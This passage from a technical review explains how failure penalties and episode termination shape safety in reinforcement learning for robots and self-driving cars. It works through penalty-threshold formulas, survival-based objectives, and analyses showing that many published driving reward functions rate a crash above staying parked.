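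The method also depends on the accuracy of V. If V overestimates the value of a fallen state by 50 points, the terminal reward is too high by nearly 50, which can encourage falling despite the offset. The error then enters the next round of targets. If V's errors grow after the method is turned on, Zhao and colleagues advise reducing σ or fixing the underlying reward first.

### Reducing future reward in proportion to the violation

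Termination is all or nothing, so it suits a fall better than a motor that runs slightly above its rated torque. *CaT* (Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues, 2024) introduced a graded version called Constraints as Terminations and tested it on the four-legged robot Solo-12. Each step has a termination probability δ. The method multiplies the reward for that step, and all reward after it, by 1 − δ instead of stopping the simulation with that probability.

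*Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula for δ. For each limit, the method divides the current violation by the largest seen so far in training, caps the result at 1 and multiplies it by a maximum probability p. δ is the largest of these products. For hard limits, such as falling over, p is 1. For soft limits, such as motor torque, it rises from 0.05 to 0.25 during training.

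If p is 0.25 and a robot exceeds a soft limit by half the largest violation seen so far, δ is 0.125 and the robot keeps 87.5% of its reward from that step onward. After ten such steps in a row, it keeps about 26%. A robot that exceeds a hard limit by as much as the largest violation seen so far keeps none.

Because δ scales down the whole reward, it shrinks penalties too, and the sign problem returns in a graded form. Suppose a robot earns 1 point for its task on a given step and loses 3 for using too much power, for a total of −2. If the same burst of power also breaks a torque limit and raises δ to 0.25, the total becomes −1.5, so breaking the limit improves the score. When δ reaches 1, the penalty disappears.

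Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues avoid this by making every term in the reward zero or positive, so a violation can only lower the return. Instead of being penalised for using power ψ, the robot receives a reward proportional to exp(−ψ/μ), where μ sets the scale. This reward is largest when the robot uses no power and approaches zero as its power use rises. They justify the rule algebraically. All four policies in their comparison of limits use positive rewards, so the comparison does not measure how much harm penalties would have done.

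With positive rewards, a robot can collect points for low power use, smooth movement and stability by standing still. Despite this risk, the four-legged robot learned to walk to targets up to 2.5 metres away in simulated lunar gravity and to bring the end of its arm to within 3.2 centimetres of them on average.

The robot broke no hard limit in 5,000 ten-second episodes on easy terrain. Training with soft limits reduced some violations more than others. A robot trained without them exceeded the knee torque limit 13.9% of the time, compared with 0.006% for the robot trained with all of them. The speed limit of 0.25 metres per second was harder to enforce, with violations falling from 22.7% of the time without soft limits to 11.6% with all of them.

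The task explains much of this. A robot walking at the limit of 0.25 metres per second covers 2.5 metres in a ten-second episode, so it can reach the farthest targets within the limit only by walking at that speed throughout. With δ capped at 0.25, it can exceed the limit to reach a target and lose only some of its reward. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues describe soft limits as strong preferences and expect some violations to remain.

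### Treating violations as lost survival

Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, work out what an agent maximises under this kind of rule. They assign each step a survival probability α, which is 1 when the agent breaks no limit and lower when it does. The target for a step becomes

α × (r + γV(s′))

This has the same form as Constraints as Terminations, with α in place of 1 − δ. In their experiments, α = exp(−λc), where c is the total size of the violations on that step and λ sets how severe the penalty is. With λ = 0.2, a violation of size 1 leaves the agent with about 82% of its present and future reward.

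The analysis also shows that adding a survival bonus, a constant η, to every reward increases the agent's objective by η times its probability of surviving a random period whose length depends on γ. A designer who wants survival to reach a given probability can raise η until it does. Some tasks already contain such a bonus. For example, if an agent has to minimise effort, measured from 0 to 1, and its reward is 1 − effort, the 1 acts as the bonus.

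Milosevic and colleagues used this reward to train simulated human bodies to walk, with limits on variables including joint torque and the force of each footstep. On the most complex body, which has 90 muscles, they compared their method with one that adjusts the penalty for effort during training. Their method's best gait was within the normal human range for 62.9% of the walking cycle, compared with 64.6% for the other method's. Their method reached its best result after 21 million training steps, and the other method after 90 million.

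The theory assumes that no reward is negative. If r or V(s′) were negative, a lower α would be an advantage, which is the fault that Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues found. Safety-Gymnasium's tasks include negative rewards, so Milosevic and colleagues added a positive constant to every reward when training on them.

The method can also fail when safety depends on a total, as in a benchmark that allows 25 units of cost per episode. The survival probability depends on the average of exp(−λG), where G is the accumulated cost, and very different totals can produce the same average. Take λ = 0.1 and two policies:

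- One always accumulates a cost of 10. Its survival probability is exp(−1), or about 37%.
- The other accumulates no cost in 37% of episodes and a cost of 1,000 in the rest. Its survival probability is also about 37%, but its average cost is 630.

Training an agent for survival does not steer it towards the policy with the lower cost. In Safety-Gymnasium's CarButton task, one of Milosevic and colleagues' two algorithms, run with fixed values of λ, either exceeded the cost limit or lost most of its reward. The results were better in tasks where a policy's survival probability is a good guide to its total cost, as it roughly was for the Ant and Half Cheetah robots. They also state that the method discourages unsafe actions without prohibiting them, so a task where certain actions must be ruled out needs another mechanism.

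### What the agent does not learn after a fall

When a fall ends the episode, the training data contains nothing about what happens next. A robot that stumbles onto soft ground and could get up in a second receives the same target as one that breaks its arm, if the last step's reward is the same. Training then does not favour a gentle fall over a hard one once a fall is unavoidable. A designer can make the penalty depend on the speed of impact, but the data still omits any damage that would happen after the episode ends.

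Recovery then needs its own training. Zhao and colleagues train a separate policy for standing up, which starts from a stored collection of fallen poses. On one of their robots, the Unitree G1, this took 25 hours, compared with 10 hours for walking. They still recommend ending an episode when the robot cannot recover, because the remaining steps would waste computing time. Following this advice requires knowing which states are beyond recovery. The 12° failure limit in Cart Pole, for example, is far from the point where the pole can no longer be recovered.

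The 1% rule for tilting that Chen and colleagues use gives a robot time to recover. A robot that tilts past 63° has 100 steps on average, or two seconds at 50 steps per second, before the episode ends. A one-second recovery attempt has about a 60% chance of running to completion. Torso contact with the ground, however, normally ends the episode immediately. To collect some experience of what happens afterwards, Chen and colleagues switch off that rule and the acceleration rule in a random 10% of their parallel simulations.

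Constraints as Terminations also lets the simulation continue after a violation, so Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues could check every episode for falls over its full ten seconds. A benchmark that stops at the first violation doesn't allow this, and an agent may lower its recorded cost by ending episodes early. But continuing the simulation does not necessarily teach the robot to recover. While δ is 1, the learning target is zero whatever the robot does, so trying to get up scores no better than lying still. Under a soft limit, at least three quarters of the future reward remains, and an action that ends the violation scores higher than one that prolongs it.

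## Calculating how large the penalty must be

Designers usually choose the size of a failure penalty by trial and error, but in some tasks they can calculate it. They work out the most reward an agent could collect before failing and the least it could collect by staying safe, then make the penalty large enough to outweigh the difference. With this penalty, an agent that earns the highest possible return never chooses a course that ends in failure.

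### A bound from the time to failure

*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) gives the simplest version of this calculation. Its example is a car approaching a pedestrian too fast to stop. The car has not hit anyone yet, but its state is unviable because braking can no longer prevent the collision. The collision must happen within the time the car would need to brake to a halt. The paper assumes that the task has a similar time limit, so that failure follows within H steps of any unsafe action.

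Failure is also permanent in this setting, so a failed agent stays where it is and receives −C on every later step. All other rewards lie between r_min and r_max.

An agent that takes an unsafe action can at best collect r_max for H steps before the −C begins, so its return is at most

[r_max × (1 − γᴴ) − C × γᴴ] ÷ (1 − γ)

An agent that takes a safe action can go on avoiding failure for ever. At worst it receives r_min on every step, so its return is at least

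r_min ÷ (1 − γ)

The second figure is larger than the first whenever

C > (r_max − r_min) ÷ γᴴ − r_max

If C is above this bound, every safe action is worth more than every unsafe one. The table gives the bound for rewards between 0 and 1. The last column sums −C over all future steps to give the one-off penalty a benchmark would need if it ended the episode at failure.

| γ | H | C per step | Equivalent one-off penalty |
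|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 1.87 | 18.7 |
| 0.9 | 100 | about 37,600 | about 376,000 |
| 0.99 | 10 | 0.11 | 10.6 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 1.73 | 173 |
| 0.999 | 10 | 0.01 | 10.1 |
| 0.999 | 100 | 0.11 | 105 |

With γ close to 1, the one-off penalty only has to be slightly larger than H, the most reward the agent can collect in H steps. With γ at 0.9, a penalty 100 steps away counts for less than a thirty-thousandth of its size, so it has to be enormous to have any effect. In that case, raising the discount factor is a much easier remedy than raising the penalty.

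The bound also shows when a task needs no penalty. With γ at 0.99, H at 10 and a largest reward of 1, C can be zero if every safe step gives a reward of at least 0.1, because ending the episode then loses enough future reward. If H is 100, every safe step has to give at least 0.64. Gymnasium's Cart Pole gives exactly 1 per step, so its survival bonus is sufficient for any H.

Negative rewards instead increase the required penalty. For a robot that loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal, r_min is −1 and r_max is 0, and the one-off penalty for an H of 10 rises from 10.6 to 111. A robot that can reach the goal in 50 steps loses only about 40 points by doing so, so a much smaller penalty would be enough. The bound is higher because it also covers a robot that stays safe but never reaches the goal.

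### What happened when the bound set the penalty

To apply the bound, an agent has to predict which actions lead to failure. Thomas and colleagues therefore have it learn a model of how the machine moves and use the model to simulate short sequences of steps. They prove that the guarantee holds even with an imperfect model, provided that the model predicts a set of possible next states that always includes the true one and the agent plans for the worst state in the set. If some action has a value of at least r_min ÷ (1 − γ) under this pessimistic planning, then the action with the highest value is safe.

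Safe Model-Based Policy Optimization recalculates the penalty C during training from the smallest and largest rewards seen so far. It simulates ten steps ahead, with a discount factor γ of 0.99. The test tasks were Hopper, Ant and Humanoid, with the survival bonus removed so that the ordinary reward would not already discourage falls, and Half Cheetah, with an added rule that the head must not touch the ground.

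The algorithm earned at least as much reward as four established methods for safe reinforcement learning, with a fraction of the failures. Part of this advantage came from its use of a learned model, which the other four methods lacked. The same algorithm with C set to zero, a fairer comparison, learned about as quickly but failed more often. When Thomas and colleagues fixed C by hand at different values, larger values led to substantially fewer failures but slower learning.

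These results support using a calculated penalty, but they do not test the theorem. The algorithm averages over the model's predictions instead of planning for the worst case, because worst-case planning made the agent too cautious to explore. The choice of ten steps was also practical, since ten worked slightly better than five. In Hopper, ten steps last 0.08 seconds. A Hopper tipping at 1 radian per second takes 25 steps to go from upright to its failure limit, so some doomed states may be more than ten steps from failure. If the true H were 25, C would have to be 0.29 instead of 0.11 for rewards between 0 and 1.

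Later work uses the same argument and assumption. *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (2025) applies the argument to agents that learn only from recorded data, to decide how low the estimated value of an unsafe action must be. *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (2026) applies it to size the penalty for a simulated car, on the assumption that a violation becomes inevitable within H steps once the car enters an unsafe course.

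### A threshold that depends on the task

The bound above assumes that a safe agent may receive the worst possible reward for ever. Massiani and colleagues replace this with the lowest value that any viable state actually has when the agent acts safely and as well as it can. Their condition is that every unviable state must be worth less than every viable one. (When time runs in discrete steps, the condition also has to allow for the reward on the step that leaves the viability kernel.)

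This is enough because any policy that leaves the viability kernel does worse than one that copies it up to the last viable moment and then switches to safe actions. Both policies collect the same rewards until the switch. After it, the policy that stays in the kernel gets at least the lowest viable value, while the one that leaves gets at most the highest unviable value. A policy that leaves the kernel therefore cannot be optimal.

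A large enough penalty always satisfies the condition, because the penalty affects only one side of it. From an unviable state, the agent will incur the penalty within some maximum time T_f whatever it does, so increasing the penalty lowers the value of every unviable state without limit. A policy that stays in the kernel never incurs the penalty, so the lowest value of any viable state does not change. Massiani and colleagues conclude that every optimal policy is safe once the penalty exceeds a finite threshold.

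When the penalty is large enough that every optimal policy is safe, each optimal policy is also the best of the safe ones. Safe policies never incur the penalty, so its size does not affect how they rank against each other. In theory, a penalty ten times larger than necessary therefore leads to the same behaviour as one that is just large enough.

In continuous time, the threshold is

(R − V_low) × e^(T_f/τ) − R

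V_low is the lowest viable value. R is what an agent would collect if it forever received the highest reward available in unviable states. The constant τ acts as the discount factor, so a reward delayed by τ counts for about 37% of its size. If the agent acts once per unit of time, a γ of 0.99 corresponds to a τ of about 99.5.

Thomas's bound has the same form, with r_max ÷ (1 − γ) in place of R and r_min ÷ (1 − γ) in place of V_low. The newer threshold is usually lower, but V_low is hard to obtain because a designer normally has to solve the task first. The newer formula is therefore more useful for understanding what raises or lowers the threshold than for calculating it.

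### The robot on the shelf

Massiani and colleagues calculate the threshold exactly for a robot that drives along a shelf of length L at speed v. If it goes over the edge, it falls for a time T_f and breaks on the ground. They use a deliberately bad reward, under which the robot loses 1 point per unit of time on the shelf, gains 1 point per unit of time while falling, and receives nothing once it reaches the far end. Without a penalty, the robot maximises its reward by driving off the edge.

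Take L = 1, v = 0.2 and τ = 1, and put the robot at the ledge. Driving to the far end takes 5 units of time and is worth −0.99 after discounting. A fall that lasts 1 unit of time earns 0.63 points, and the penalty at the end of it counts for 37% of its size. Falling is the worse choice if the penalty is larger than

(0.99 + 0.63) ÷ 0.37 ≈ 4.4

If the fall takes 5 units of time, the robot earns 0.99 points, slightly more than before, but the penalty is discounted to 0.67% of its full size. The threshold rises to about 295. For a fall of 10 units, it is about 44,000. The robot breaks in the same way each time, and nearly all of the increase comes from the delay.

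A designer can counter the delay by discounting less, but discounting too little raises the threshold again. For the fall of 1 unit, the threshold drops from 27 when τ is 0.25 to 4.4 when τ is 1. It rises to 5.4 when τ is 10, because the agent then gives more weight to the points it loses by crossing the shelf.

### Rewards that make failure attractive

The second example is a simplified satellite with a weak thruster. It fails if it comes within 1 unit of the planet's centre or moves more than 15 units away, out of radio range. The aim is to rest 10 units from the centre. Massiani and colleagues divided the possible distances and speeds into a grid and computed the value functions by brute force, with γ = 0.6.

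If the satellite receives 1 point for resting at the right distance and nothing otherwise, any penalty above zero is enough. The satellite can reach the resting point from every viable state, and it never earns a point from a state where failure is unavoidable.

Such a reward is hard to learn from, because an untrained agent almost never receives it. Designers therefore often use reward shaping, which adds rewards that guide learning but do not measure the desired outcome. One natural choice is to give 1 point whenever the distance is between 9 and 11, at any speed. A satellite that passes through this band too fast to stop then collects points before failing, which raises the threshold to 111.

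Another choice is to deduct 1 point whenever the satellite's speed is 2 or more, with a further deduction for using the thruster. A satellite that can still be saved then loses points while it brakes, so its state can be worth less than that of a doomed satellite. The threshold for the penalty becomes 136.

Both numbers are large partly because γ is so low that a penalty nine steps away is discounted to about a hundredth of its size. Yet the three rewards share the same dynamics, γ and definition of failure, and the necessary penalty still ranges from almost nothing to 136. A penalty of 100 may be far above the threshold in one task but too small when a designer copies it to another.

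The examples suggest that a designer should penalise the earliest reliable sign of failure. If the designer penalises the shelf robot when it crosses the ledge instead of when it hits the ground, the time to failure is zero, and the threshold for the fall of 5 units drops from 295 to about 1. The sign has to be reliable because a penalty on a state from which the agent could have recovered also rules out the recovery, as Cart Pole's 12° limit does.

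Positive rewards in unviable states are best avoided. Gymnasium's Hopper, for example, receives its reward for forward speed even when it is falling forward and can no longer recover. The designer rarely knows exactly where the viability kernel ends, but can limit the speed reward to states where the torso is close to upright.

Negative rewards in viable states also raise the threshold. A deduction for every step, for example, lowers the value of every state where the robot is safe but far from the goal. Rewarding arrival instead avoids this, and the discount factor still makes an early arrival worth more than a late one. Positive rewards in viable states and negative rewards in unviable states never raise the threshold.

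### Doomed states that take a long time to fail

Both calculations need an upper limit on the time to failure, and many standard models of movement do not have one. In a common model of walking, which treats the body as an inverted pendulum, a robot that starts just outside the viability kernel takes longer to fall the closer it starts to the kernel's edge. The number of steps it can take before falling has no upper limit, so no finite penalty is large enough for every starting state.

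Massiani and colleagues argue that this is a fault in the models. Numerical studies of walking, including some of the same pendulum model, found that a walker that can avoid falling can always stop within two steps. In a comparable model of landing honeybees, the bees never touch down because they keep slowing as they approach the surface. Real bees land because their legs reach it first. A model can therefore be good enough for control but useless for estimating the time to failure. A designer who needs H or T_f is better off measuring it, for example by starting a simulated robot in states from which a fall seems unavoidable and recording how long the best available controller can delay it.

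### Reading a penalty as a detour

*Safety-Aware Task Composition for Discrete and Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (Leahy, Mann and Serlin, 2023) sets the penalty for a step in a forbidden region at a multiple of the ordinary step penalty. If all ordinary steps carry the same small penalty and the task has no randomness, this multiple is the most extra steps the agent will take to avoid one forbidden step. For example, if an ordinary step loses 0.1 points and the multiple is 50, a forbidden step loses 5 points and the agent will take up to 50 extra steps to avoid it.

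Leahy and colleagues use the same multiple of 50 to rank different kinds of failure. The penalty for passing through a worse region or finishing in the wrong place is 250 points, 50 times the penalty for passing through a bad region. The penalty for the worst ending is 50 times larger again, at 12,500 points. Each level outweighs any reasonable detour at the level below, but the penalties quickly become very large compared with the 0.1 points the agent loses on an ordinary step.

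### When no policy is perfectly safe

The two theorems also assume that the agent can avoid failure with certainty. If a strong enough gust of wind can knock over a robot from any position, its viability kernel is empty and the theorems do not apply. Massiani and colleagues expect a failure penalty to make the policy worse at such tasks.

Thomas and colleagues sketch an extension to random dynamics. They call an action acceptable if the agent can keep its chance of ever failing below p. They assume that after any other action, failure follows within H steps with a probability of at least q. The resulting bound on C involves division by

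q × γᴴ − p

and is valid only if this is positive. They also note that q cannot be larger than p, which makes the expression negative, so no penalty satisfies the condition as stated.

If one action carries a risk just below p and another a risk just above it, a penalty hardly distinguishes between them, so a small difference in other rewards can determine which is better. The bound works if there is a gap between the risks of acceptable and unacceptable actions. Suppose that acceptable actions carry at most a 1% risk and all others at least a 50% risk within ten steps. With γ at 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, C must then exceed 1.24, about twelve times the figure for a task without randomness.

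Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2024), in *ROSARL*, make this gap part of the calculation. They call a policy safe if it makes failure as unlikely as possible, so a task can have safe policies even if all of them sometimes fail. The *Minmax penalty* is the smallest penalty that makes every optimal policy safe in this sense, whatever the task rewards are. Their estimate depends on two properties of the task:

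- The diameter D is the largest number of steps that an episode can last on average, over all starting states and all policies that eventually reach an end.
- The controllability C is the smallest difference, other than zero, that a change of policy can make to the chance of failure. (This C has nothing to do with the C in Thomas's bound. Only policies that always take the same action in the same state count, since otherwise the difference could be arbitrarily small.)

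A reward at failure is low enough if it is below

(R_min − R_max) × D ÷ C

where R_min and R_max are the smallest and largest task rewards. The reasoning resembles that of the earlier bounds. A riskier policy can gain at most (R_max − R_min) × D in task rewards. It also fails more often by at least C, so a penalty of P costs it at least C × P more on average. If P is above (R_max − R_min) × D ÷ C, the risk cannot pay.

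Suppose that a robot can reach its goal in 2 steps across ice, with a 10% chance of falling on the second, or in 12 steps on dry ground with no chance of falling. Each step costs 1 point, except that the step onto the goal is free. There is no discounting. With a penalty of P points for a fall, the two routes are worth

ice: −1 − 0.1 × P

dry ground: −11

The robot takes the dry route if P is above 100. The formula gives (−1 − 0) × 12 ÷ 0.1 = −120, so any penalty above 120 is certain to be enough. If the risk on the ice were only 0.1%, the formula would give −12,000. The penalty has to grow as the difference in risk shrinks, because it must make the robot take the longer route however little safety it gains.

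The formula works only if the range of rewards includes zero. If the step onto the goal also gave a reward of −1, R_min and R_max would both be −1 and the formula would give a threshold of zero, but the robot would cross the ice unless the penalty exceeded 101. This happens because, when every reward is negative, an agent can gain just by shortening the episode.

### Is a smaller penalty always unsafe?

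The formula first appeared with a much stronger claim, that the optimal policy is unsafe for every task reward if the reward at failure is above this number. This would make the formula an exact threshold.

A small example shows that this is wrong. A robot walks down a corridor for ten steps, and on the last step goes through one of two doors. One door leads to a goal worth 1 point, and the other leads to a pit. All other steps are worth nothing. Here D is 10, and C is 1 because the robot either certainly falls or certainly does not. Rewards range from 0 to 1, so the formula gives −10. Yet a reward of −1 for the pit already makes the goal better by 2 points.

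The claim still fails if the task rewards take other values between 0 and 1. The robot receives the same rewards in the corridor whichever door it later chooses, and at the doors any negative reward for the pit is worse than the reward for the goal. The smallest sufficient penalty is therefore just above zero, but the formula gives 10. A designer can use the formula to find a penalty that is large enough, but a smaller one may also be safe.

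In the 2024 version, Nangue Tasse and colleagues no longer treat the formula as exact. They use D and C only to set lower and upper bounds on the Minmax penalty. They also prove that estimating the penalty accurately is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently for every large task. An engineer who wants the smallest sufficient penalty for a complicated robot will therefore usually have to use an estimate.

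### Letting the agent estimate its own penalty

In *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL*, Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues (2026) estimate the required penalty as the agent trains. The agent tracks the lowest and highest values it has estimated for any state, and the penalty for failure is the difference between them. The method works with any standard training algorithm and adds no settings for the designer to tune.

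The difference between the extreme values is a proxy for (R_max − R_min) × D, the most that one policy could gain over another. The penalty also scales with the rewards, so doubling every reward doubles the penalty. The terminal reward of Zhao and colleagues makes each failure a fixed amount worse than continuing, whereas this method gives all failures the same penalty, which grows with the range of values.

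The estimate omits the division by C, so it can be too small when risks are slight. In the ice example, the values range over about 10 points. With a penalty of 10, the ice is worth −2 and dry ground −11, so the robot still accepts a 10% chance of falling. When a bad choice makes failure almost certain, C is close to 1 and omitting it makes little difference.

Nangue Tasse and colleagues first found the optimal policy for a range of penalties in a chain walk, where the agent moves along a short row of states. Small penalties could lead to policies that failed more often than necessary, and large ones could slow learning. The same pattern appeared with penalties from 0 to 5 in a grid where the agent has to reach a goal without stepping into lava. The learned penalty gave a low failure rate without the slow learning caused by the largest penalties.

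In the lava grid, the agent could also slip at random when it moved. Without slips, a fairly small learned penalty was enough. As slips became more likely, the learned penalty grew and the agent took longer routes away from the lava. It still failed more often, because it started right next to the lava and could slip into it before getting away.

The main test was a harder version of Safety Gym's goal task, in which a collision ends the episode. The researchers added the learned penalty to TRPO, a widely used training method. They compared the result with TRPO alone and with two methods that try to keep cost within a limit, which they set to zero. Those three methods earned high rewards in short episodes that often ended in a collision. The agent with the learned penalty failed far less often and still reached the goal, although it earned less reward.

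Its reward is lower partly because the task rewards the robot for moving towards the goal, and so gives it less for going round a hazard. The cost limit of zero also matters, because benchmarks commonly allow a cost of 25 and the comparison does not show how the methods would rank at that level. In a simpler task with a single pillar to avoid, varying the amount of random movement had little effect on either the failure rate or the reward.

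### What the calculations leave to the designer

These results all concern optimal policies, which a trained policy only approximates. In the satellite example, with no task reward and a penalty of 1, every viable state has a value of zero, and the doomed states that take longest to fail have values of about −0.005. An agent whose value estimates are off by 0.01 can mistake one for the other. A larger penalty widens the gap but also makes the values harder to learn accurately.

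The results also depend on the designer having labelled every failure. In Lunar Lander, the rules do not count flying off the top of the screen as a failure, so no failure penalty, however large, discourages it. Raising the penalty from 100 to 10,000 can even encourage it, because flying away avoids the risk of crashing while trying to land.

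## Checking how much risk a reward function accepts

A penalty above the calculated threshold keeps an optimal agent out of failure only if some policy can avoid failure with certainty. No driving policy can do this on a public road, because every trip carries some risk of a collision. An optimal agent will then accept that risk whenever the reward is large enough to outweigh it.

Suppose a cautious plan earns g₀ points on average and fails with probability q₀, while a riskier plan earns g₁ and fails with probability q₁. Both averages already allow for rewards lost when a failure cuts the episode short. If each failure carries a penalty of P, the riskier plan has the higher expected return when

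g₁ − g₀ > (q₁ − q₀) × P

With P at 100, each extra percentage point of crash risk lowers the expected reward by 1 point. An agent that gains 5 points by cutting a corner will do so unless that adds at least five percentage points to its chance of crashing. If P is 1,000, the limit is half a percentage point. As with the benchmarks that deduct 100 points, only the penalty's size relative to the other rewards matters.

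### When a crash scores better than staying parked

*Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving* (2023) presents checks that apply this reasoning to a reward function without training an agent. Knox, Allievi and colleagues surveyed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars and examined ten of them closely. Only one of the ten fully stated its reward function, discount factor, termination rules and time step, so they had to get the missing details from the researchers who wrote the other nine.

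One check compares the returns of two trips. In the first, the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. In the second, it never leaves its parking space. Nearly everyone would prefer the second trip, so its return should be higher. Collisions appeared to be impossible in one of the ten tasks, which left nine reward functions to test. In seven of them, the trip that ended in a crash had the higher return.

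The reward function published with CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, gives 1 point per metre of progress. By Knox and colleagues' reading, total collision damage deducts 0.00002 points, as much as the car earns by moving forward 0.02 millimetres. A car that drives 500 metres and then crashes gets about 501 points, while a parked car gets 0. In CIRL, a method trained in the same simulator, hitting a pedestrian deducts 100 points, but a car travelling at 60 km/h earns 60 points every tenth of a second, so it regains those points in less than two tenths of a second.

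Knox and colleagues left out discounting and assumed that the car drove almost perfectly until the crash. Both assumptions favour the crash, but correcting them could hardly reverse a margin of hundreds or thousands of points. One of the seven functions deserves an exception because its task was a racing video game, where real-world safety standards do not apply. Without it, six of the remaining eight functions score the crash higher than staying parked.

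Bipedal Walker fails the same comparison, because a robot that falls halfway along the course outscores one that stands still.

### Finding the indifference point

A function that rates a certain crash below staying parked may still rate a likely crash above it. To find out how likely, Knox and colleagues add a third trip, in which the car reaches its destination, and solve for the chance of success p at which driving and idling are equally good:

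G(idle) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

G is the return for each trip. They call p the *indifference point*, but below the term refers to the chance of a crash, 1 − p, which is easier to compare with other risks.

One of the two functions that passed the parking check trains a car to cross an intersection. The car loses 0.01 points on every step of 0.2 seconds, loses 10 for a collision and gains 1 for reaching the other side. A crossing takes about 4 seconds, and the time limit is 20 seconds. The three returns are

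- idle: −1
- success: 1 − 0.2 = 0.8
- crash halfway: −10 − 0.1 = −10.1

This gives

p = (−1 + 10.1) ÷ (0.8 + 10.1) ≈ 0.835

Driving therefore scores better than waiting as long as fewer than 16.5% of crossings end in a crash.

To make such figures comparable, Knox and colleagues convert them to kilometres per collision. At the indifference point, the car completes p ÷ (1 − p), or about 5.06, crossings for every crash, and also drives half a crossing before the crash itself. Each crossing is about 20 metres long, so the result is

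(5.06 + 0.5) × 0.02 ≈ 0.11 km per collision

How much risk the reward function accepts depends partly on settings unrelated to safety. The same paper uses a 60-second limit for intersections where the view is blocked. If the crossing still takes 4 seconds, waiting loses 3 points instead of 1, and the indifference point rises to about 35%. Applying the training discount factor of 0.99 to the original example lowers its indifference point to about 13%.

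LeTS-Drive, which steers a car through a crowd, has the strictest of the nine reward functions. Its collision penalty is 1,000 × (v² + 0.5), where v is the car's speed in metres per second. At the car's average speed of 1.35 metres per second, a collision deducts about 2,326 points. The returns are about −2,342 for a crash, −120 for idling until the time limit and −31 for success. The published appendix prints −515.71 for the crash, but its value for p matches −2,342. The indifference point is 3.8%, or 1.02 kilometres per collision.

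### The comparison with a drunk teenager

Knox and colleagues compared these distances with the records of American drivers. Drivers aged 16 and 17 cover the fewest kilometres per police-reported collision. They estimated the figure for a drunk driver of that age by multiplying the crash risk by 37, a published estimate for drivers with blood alcohol at or above 0.08%.

LeTS-Drive's reward function was the strictest of the nine, but even it would accept a policy that crashes about 2,000 times as often as a drunk teenage driver. The teenager's rate works out at roughly one collision per 2,000 kilometres.

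The human figures are rough because police reports miss many minor collisions, while a simulator can count every touch. The result for LeTS-Drive also depends on the assumed speed. At 10 metres per second, its collision penalty is about 100,500 points, and with the other figures unchanged, the indifference point becomes about 45 kilometres per collision. One collision every 45 kilometres is still around 45 times the crash rate of the drunk teenager, so even a generous correction would not close the gap.

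### The penalty for a one-in-a-million risk

Take a task with round numbers, in which success earns 200 points, a crash deducts 100 and idling earns 0. If q is the chance of a crash, acting and idling are equally good when

200 × (1 − q) − 100 × q = 0

which gives q = 2/3. An agent that crashes on six attempts out of ten still averages 20 points, so this function rates it above an agent that never tries.

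To move the indifference point to a chosen q, the penalty has to be

P = 200 × (1 − q) ÷ q

| Highest acceptable chance of a crash | Penalty needed |
|---|---|
| 2 in 3 | 100 |
| 1 in 10 | 1,800 |
| 1 in 100 | 19,800 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 200 million |

Limiting the accepted risk to one crash per million trips requires a penalty two million times the one in the original task. Copying a penalty of 100 from a benchmark therefore means accepting a level of risk that few people would tolerate in a vehicle.

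Comparing a trip with idling tests only the decision to set out. The same crash penalty also determines which risks the agent accepts once the car is moving. Suppose a shortcut is worth 10 points. With a penalty of 100, the agent takes the shortcut if doing so raises the chance of a crash by less than ten percentage points. With a penalty of 200 million, the increase must be below 1 in 20 million.

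The designer still has to decide how much risk is acceptable. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every outcome in money, so that the weights follow from prices people already use. For example, the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. If a passenger values a trip at $20, the break-even risk of a death is 20 ÷ 11,600,000, or about 1.7 in a million. A death then weighs 580,000 times as much as a trip, which is close to the ratio of a million in the table's last row. Other outcomes are harder to convert, and Knox and colleagues mention the penalties for breaking traffic laws, which range from fines to prison.

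Another way to set the weights is to ask people to choose between two hypothetical outcomes at a time, as Shi and Knox (2026) do in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*. Each answer rules out the weights that would have led to the opposite choice, and the next pair splits the remaining possibilities roughly in half. For instance, someone might prefer a fleet that stays parked to one that completes 10,000 trips and has one crash. If each trip earns 200 points, the penalty for that crash must then be above 2 million points.

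### Is a mild penalty necessary for learning?

An untrained agent crashes often, so with a strict penalty it may correctly learn not to drive. With a penalty of 200 million, an agent that crashes once in 1,000 trips averages about −200,000 points per trip. It does better by staying parked, but then it gets no practice and never becomes safe enough to drive. On this view, a mild penalty makes learning possible.

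Knox and colleagues reply that no fixed penalty will always discourage crashes without also discouraging driving, because the right size depends on how well the agent already drives. The task's true reward should not depend on the learner's skill, since a crash does the same harm whether a beginner or an expert causes it. They suggest starting from a better policy, or training with a mild penalty that rises to its true value as the agent improves.

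They supported their reply with argument alone and listed an experimental test as future work. But the reply is sound as a rule for judging a finished agent. A designer can train with whatever penalty works and then score the agent with the penalty that reflects the harm.

Eight of the surveyed papers' research teams described how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had adjusted the function by trial and error until the agent learned acceptable behaviour. This common practice selects penalties that help the agent learn, but it does not check how much risk those penalties accept.

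### Driving rewards since the survey

Later reviews have mostly sorted reward functions by the terms they contain. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, found that many papers use a fixed, hand-set collision penalty. Such a penalty is the same for a scrape at walking pace as for hitting a pedestrian at speed. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) classifies reward terms by purpose, such as comfort or safety. Listing a function's terms cannot show whether it rewards dangerous driving more than staying parked.

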